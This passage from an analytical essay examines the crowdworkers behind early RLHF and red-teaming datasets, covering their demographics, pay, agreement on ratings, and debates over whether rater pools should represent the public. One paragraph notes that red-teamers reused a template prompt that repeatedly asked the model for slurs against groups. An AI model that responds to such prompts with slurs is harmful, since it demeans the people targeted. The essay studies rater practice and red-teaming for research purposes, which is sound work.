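Red-teaming work was just as concentrated. Ganguli and colleagues used 307 workers from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful responses between November 2021 and June 2022. About 50 people made roughly 80% of those attempts, averaging more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30.

The demographic table omits 209 of the 324 workers, so it may include few or none of these 50 people. It is unlikely that all 50 are missing, since people who did hundreds of tasks were presumably easier to reach with a survey, but nothing published rules it out. The public dataset lists an anonymous worker number and the worker's site for each attempt, so anyone can measure how concentrated the work was, but nobody can link the attempts to age or ethnicity. Ganguli and colleagues noted that they therefore could not study whether workers'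 demographics affected their attacks.

Pay probably contributed to the concentration. Mechanical Turk workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The researchers found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which came to at least $15 to $19. California's minimum wage was $15 in 2022. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. These were good rates for Mechanical Turk, where just over half of the US workers surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Turkers in this canvassing* (2016) reported making less than $5 an hour. To get through sets faster, some workers reused a template, repeatedly asking the model for an insulting term, beginning with a given letter, for one group or another.

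Workers also disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three Upwork workers rate the success of each of 1,000 attempts on a five-point scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 when they counted the original attacker as a fourth rater. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. They called the agreement "poor to fair". Rating a whole attack is a different task from choosing the worse of two responses, but both depend on what a person considers harmful.

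### The comparison with the US population

Ganguli and colleagues compared their workers with the US population, which neither Bai and colleagues nor OpenAI had done. They wrote that White people were "slightly over-represented", at 79% of the workers and 75.8% of the country. They also reported that 66% of workers had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% nationally.

The worker percentages don't match the table printed beside them. Of the 115 people in the table, 81.7% were White and 64.3% had a degree. Adding the 28 select workers gives 113 White people out of 143 (79.0%) and 94 people with degrees (65.7%). Ganguli and colleagues probably calculated their percentages from both surveys and printed the results of only one, though they did not say so.

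The bigger problem is that the 75.8% must include White Hispanic people. The Census Bureau asks about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions, so its figures can count the same person as both Hispanic and White, according to its *Nation Continues to Age as It Becomes More Diverse* (2022). White people who are not Hispanic made up only about 58% of the population in the 2020 census, according to Axios' *More than 400 U.S. counties are now minority white* (2021). Anthropic's survey listed "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish" as an alternative to "White", so the closest match is the category defined in the U.S. Census Bureau's *White alone, not Hispanic or Latino*, which covers people who said they were not Hispanic and gave White as their only race.

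All the workers were adults, so the fairest comparison is with adults. The last column gives 2019 figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Adult resident population of the United States, by race and ethnicity*.

| Group | Both surveys (143 workers) | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 79.0% (113) | 62.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.4% (2) | 16.4% |
| Black | 7.7% (11) | 12.2% |
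| Asian | 4.2% (6) | 6.0% |

On this comparison, White workers were over-represented by 16 percentage points, not three. Almost all of the excess was among the general workers, whose White share was 19 points higher than the adult population's. Among the select workers, the gap was five points, or between one and two people.

This correction assumes that Hispanic workers chose "Hispanic". A worker who was both White and Hispanic had to pick one, and some may have picked "White". If the 143 workers had matched the adult population, about 23 would have been Hispanic, but only two said they were. If 21 more Hispanic workers had ticked "White", non-Hispanic White workers would make up about 64% of the group, close to the national figure. So many are unlikely to have done that when the survey listed "Hispanic" as an option. In the Pew survey, 77% of Mechanical Turk's US workers were White, compared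 with 65% of working adults, so the imbalance probably came mostly from where Anthropic recruited, and not from how it chose among the people it found there.

The gap in education is more certain. The 32.9% is the share of people with a bachelor's degree or higher, according to PNPI's *Black Students in Higher Education*, while Anthropic's survey offered only "college degree", which could include a two-year degree. The gap would disappear only if 47 of the 78 workers who chose that answer meant a two-year degree.

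### What Bai and colleagues said about representation

Bai and colleagues connected the model's behavior to the crowdworkers' background once. When they asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the model replied that it had no opinion, then described US law and American public opinion. They thought this focus on the US might be a problem, and called it a likely result of training the model in English with US-based crowdworkers. They didn't test this explanation, and a model that had learned mostly from American websites might have answered the same way whoever rated its answers.

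Anthropic's researchers also attached a condition to their main result. Users should prefer a response about as often as the preference model predicts, provided that the crowdworkers represent those users well. The researchers did not examine whether the crowdworkers did.

In their closing discussion, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had let crowdworkers' common sense define good behavior. They thought this was enough to test whether the training technique worked, but it left open how a publicly available assistant should behave, which they did not think researchers alone should decide. They suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a shared set of comparisons, under rules that gave more of society a say. At the time, they wrote, private companies, which included Anthropic, made such decisions opaquely, and people with a financial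 interest held the power.

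## What neither paper reported, and whether the make-up of the pool matters

OpenAI and Anthropic both described how they recruited raters, but they left out different details.

| | OpenAI (InstructGPT) | Anthropic (2022 assistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Invited pool | Candidates from Upwork and Scale AI, number unpublished | US Mechanical Turk workers with Masters status, plus Upwork freelancers |
| Selection rule | Agreement with researchers, graded writing, range of cultural groups covered | Amount of work done, then quality of conversations |
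| Survey responses | 19 of about 40 | 28 of about 30 select workers; 115 general workers |
| Countries | Ten nationalities among 18 respondents | US-based; no nationality figures |
| Pay | Unpublished; 17 of 19 respondents called it fair | Above California's minimum wage; about $15–$20 an hour for red-teaming |
| Share of work per person | Unpublished | About 20 people produced 80% of the early data |

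The two surveys overlap only on gender, age, ethnicity and education.

### The missing information

Neither company published anything about its raters' politics, religion or income. These traits probably made little difference to most of InstructGPT's data. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers tag prompts, and 7.7% of those tagged in the reward model's training set asked for opinionated content, while 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. If those shares hold for all 33,000 prompts, each of 40 labelers rated answers to about 64 requests for opinions and nine for moral judgments on average, and nobody can check which way those ratings leaned.

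The surveys also left out occupation. OpenAI generally told labelers to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, but readers cannot tell whether anyone who judged a medical answer knew any medicine.

Neither company described the people it turned away. OpenAI's agreement cutoffs may have removed more candidates from some countries than from others, and Anthropic's preference for sophisticated conversation may have favored graduates. Among Anthropic's respondents, 18% of select workers had no degree, compared with 35% of general workers. This difference is consistent with a preference that favored graduates, but Anthropic also recruited the two groups differently, which could explain it.

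Neither company published demographic figures weighted by how many judgments each rater made, so readers can't tell what proportion of the judgments came from, for example, women or people over 45.

Both surveys were anonymous, so nobody can link a rater's choices to the rater's background, and Ganguli and colleagues could not test for demographic effects. Anonymity protects people from the client who pays them. Removing names would not have been enough in such a small team, because only one of the 28 select respondents was Black and only one reported a hearing difficulty. Researchers who talked with the group every day could probably have recognized either person from a linked record.

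An outside organization could hold the linked records and publish results only for large groups, but a team of 28 is too small for that. Three select workers were 45 or older. Even if each had made thousands of comparisons, a difference between their ratings and their colleagues' might reflect their individual personalities rather than their age.

### How later writers read the tables

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote that about 68% of Anthropic's raters were White, drawn from an initial population that was about 82% White. This suggests that Anthropic's selection made the group more diverse, but the 82% describes the general workers, whom Anthropic recruited on Mechanical Turk, and about half of the select group came from Upwork.

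If 14 of the 28 select respondents came from Mechanical Turk and had the same racial mix as the general workers, 11 or 12 of them would have been White. That leaves 7 or 8 White people among the 14 from Upwork. Hiring on Upwork, rather than choosing good writers on Mechanical Turk, would then explain the whole difference in racial mix between the select and general workers.

In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of the documents behind six families of models, Chalkidis (2025) describes Anthropic's raters using only the figures for the select workers. This leaves out the people who mainly did the red-teaming, who were older and more often White. Of the 28 select workers, 25 (89%) were under 45, but Chalkidis reports that about 80% of the raters were 45 or younger. The lower figure seems to omit the two youngest workers.

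Chalkidis places 53% of the InstructGPT labelers in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. But the 53% is the share who gave Southeast Asian as an ethnicity, and the 17% is the share with American nationality. OpenAI published no figures on where its labelers lived.

### What happens when the raters change

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine language models multiple-choice questions from Pew opinion polls and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned toward the views of liberal, well-educated and high-income people more than its untuned models did. The researchers noted that these groups resembled InstructGPT's labelers, who were mostly young and had degrees.

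This is weak evidence that the labelers caused the shift. OpenAI reported nothing about their politics or income. Only three of 18 respondents were American, and a young graduate in Dhaka may not share the opinions of one in Boston. The extra training also brought in the researchers' instructions and the customers' prompts, either of which could have moved a model toward opinions common among educated American liberals. To separate the causes, researchers would have to keep the instructions and prompts the same and change only the labelers.

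Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to that design in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They collected 27,375 ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained models on the ratings of different groups. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. The researchers' choices also had a large effect. Keeping raters' disagreements in the training data reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's answer.

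Other studies analyzed ratings without training models on them. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels from 1,484 people whose mix of sex, age and race matched that of the US population. People's backgrounds significantly affected their judgments in tasks that included rating how offensive or polite a text was.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their individual profiles, which neither 2022 survey did. But participants chose what to discuss with the models, so a difference between two groups' ratings may be partly due to the topics they chose.

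A small change in the pool could have a large effect where raters are closely divided. Suppose a model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B before reinforcement learning, and a share p of raters prefers A. A reward model that predicts this share exactly will score A higher by log(p/(1 − p)). With the drift penalty described earlier, the average reward is highest when the model's odds of giving A are

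(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

OpenAI set β at 0.02 for InstructGPT, which makes the exponent 50. If 51% of raters prefer A, the best policy gives A 88% of the time, but if 49% do, it gives A 12% of the time. Replacing one labeler in 40 could move the share by 2.5 points. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate what happened to InstructGPT, because actual training stops short of this optimum and reward models are not accurate enough to detect such small differences reliably.

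Recent models give much more uniform advice than people would. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had ten people choose between two courses of action in each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas, then told 25 models to recommend one. Where people split about evenly, a typical model still made the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families, on average at least 83% favored the same action.

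One company's raters cannot explain why models from different companies agree, so shared causes, such as similar training text, probably contribute. Even when at least eight of the ten people chose the same action, some of the most capable models recommended the other one in 15–20% of cases. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not train models on different groups' choices, so their results cannot show how much different raters would have changed the advice.

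### Whether raters should represent the public

Even if the make-up of the pool changes the model, the pool may not need to mirror the population. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this depends on why a company asks raters for their judgments.

Raters may be an extension of the designers, who lack the time to judge every answer themselves. In that case, designers should choose people who judge as they would, and can overrule the raters freely. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI tested candidates for agreement with its researchers, who wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If that was the purpose, one would expect the pool to resemble the designers.

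Raters may instead supply evidence about something the designers don't know. The company then needs experts for a question of fact, such as a drug dose, and something like a representative poll for a question about what a community finds offensive. Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 project as a search for such evidence, because Bai and colleagues mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

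Finally, raters may have authority to decide how a model behaves, much as a small legislature would. Coyne thinks the raters must then be a random or representative group, and the company must have agreed to be bound by their decisions. Neither company set up its 2022 project this way.

Coyne mainly worries that companies will mix these purposes. If a company presents ratings as the public's judgment but removes raters who disagree with its staff, it appears to share responsibility while keeping control. Coyne finds milder conflicts in both 2022 projects. OpenAI asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, which suggests it wanted independent evidence. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which made their judgments less independent.

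The charge against OpenAI seems weak, because a researcher who wants to catch offensive language can sensibly hire people who recognize slurs the researcher would miss. Coyne allows for this elsewhere in the argument by accepting that a designer may prefer to follow a community's standards.

Coyne recommends a separate rating process for each kind of question. The company could choose a model's tone, qualified people could check medical facts, and a representative group could decide how the model handles political controversies. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh the processes when they conflict, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises the same question of who should decide.

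In *Position*, a paper on disagreement among raters, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) want companies to recruit raters as pollsters recruit respondents. A company would define the population it wants to reflect, set quotas for different groups, and correct any remaining imbalance by giving some people's answers more weight. This would be hard with teams as small as those of 2022. Hispanic people made up 16.4% of US adults but only one of Anthropic's 28 select respondents, so that person's answers would have to count for between four and five people. Quotas would also conflict with the legal limits on hiring that OpenAI cited.

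Xu and colleagues also want datasets to keep each rater's answer, because a majority label hides real differences of opinion. They cite an analysis of two recent preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements looked like mistakes.

### Ratings that may not be preferences

Some disagreement may come from raters who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of polling research to argue in *Position* that people often answer questions they have never thought about, or form a view on the spot from the wording. A representative pool would not remove this source of disagreement.

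They searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request.

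When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not avoid it by recruiting a different mix of people. The remaining raters judged requests about 13 points more harshly on average. Part of that difference may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency tends to keep harsh raters.

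The objection is weaker against the 2022 data, because OpenAI and Anthropic trained their reward models on comparisons. A person's score for a greeting can drift from 50 to 100 without changing which of two replies they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier. But neither company published a test where raters judged the same comparison twice, so we don't know how often they would have changed their minds.

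### What the companies publish now

OpenAI and Anthropic have published much less about their raters since 2022. Chalkidis, whose survey covers models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025, found nothing further about hiring or selection in OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onward. In its Claude 3 document, Anthropic mentions "several data work platforms" that hire and manage workers, who choose between outputs, evaluate them and try to provoke failures. It makes a similar statement in the Claude 4 document. Chalkidis found no figures in either document for the number of workers or their backgrounds.

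Companies have also given part of the judging to AI. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model evaluates answers against written principles. In its documentation for Claude 2, Anthropic presented this as a way to make explicit the values that human feedback leaves implicit. Outsiders can dispute a written principle more easily than a pattern in thousands of comparisons, but Anthropic still chose the principles.

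Companies increasingly pay specialists for human judgments. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well models answer health questions, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who it said had practiced in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties. Such credentials are good evidence that someone can spot a dangerous dose, but much weaker evidence that they know how an assistant should discuss assisted dying. HealthBench tests finished models, however, and Chalkidis found no comparable description of the people whose ratings had trained GPT-5.
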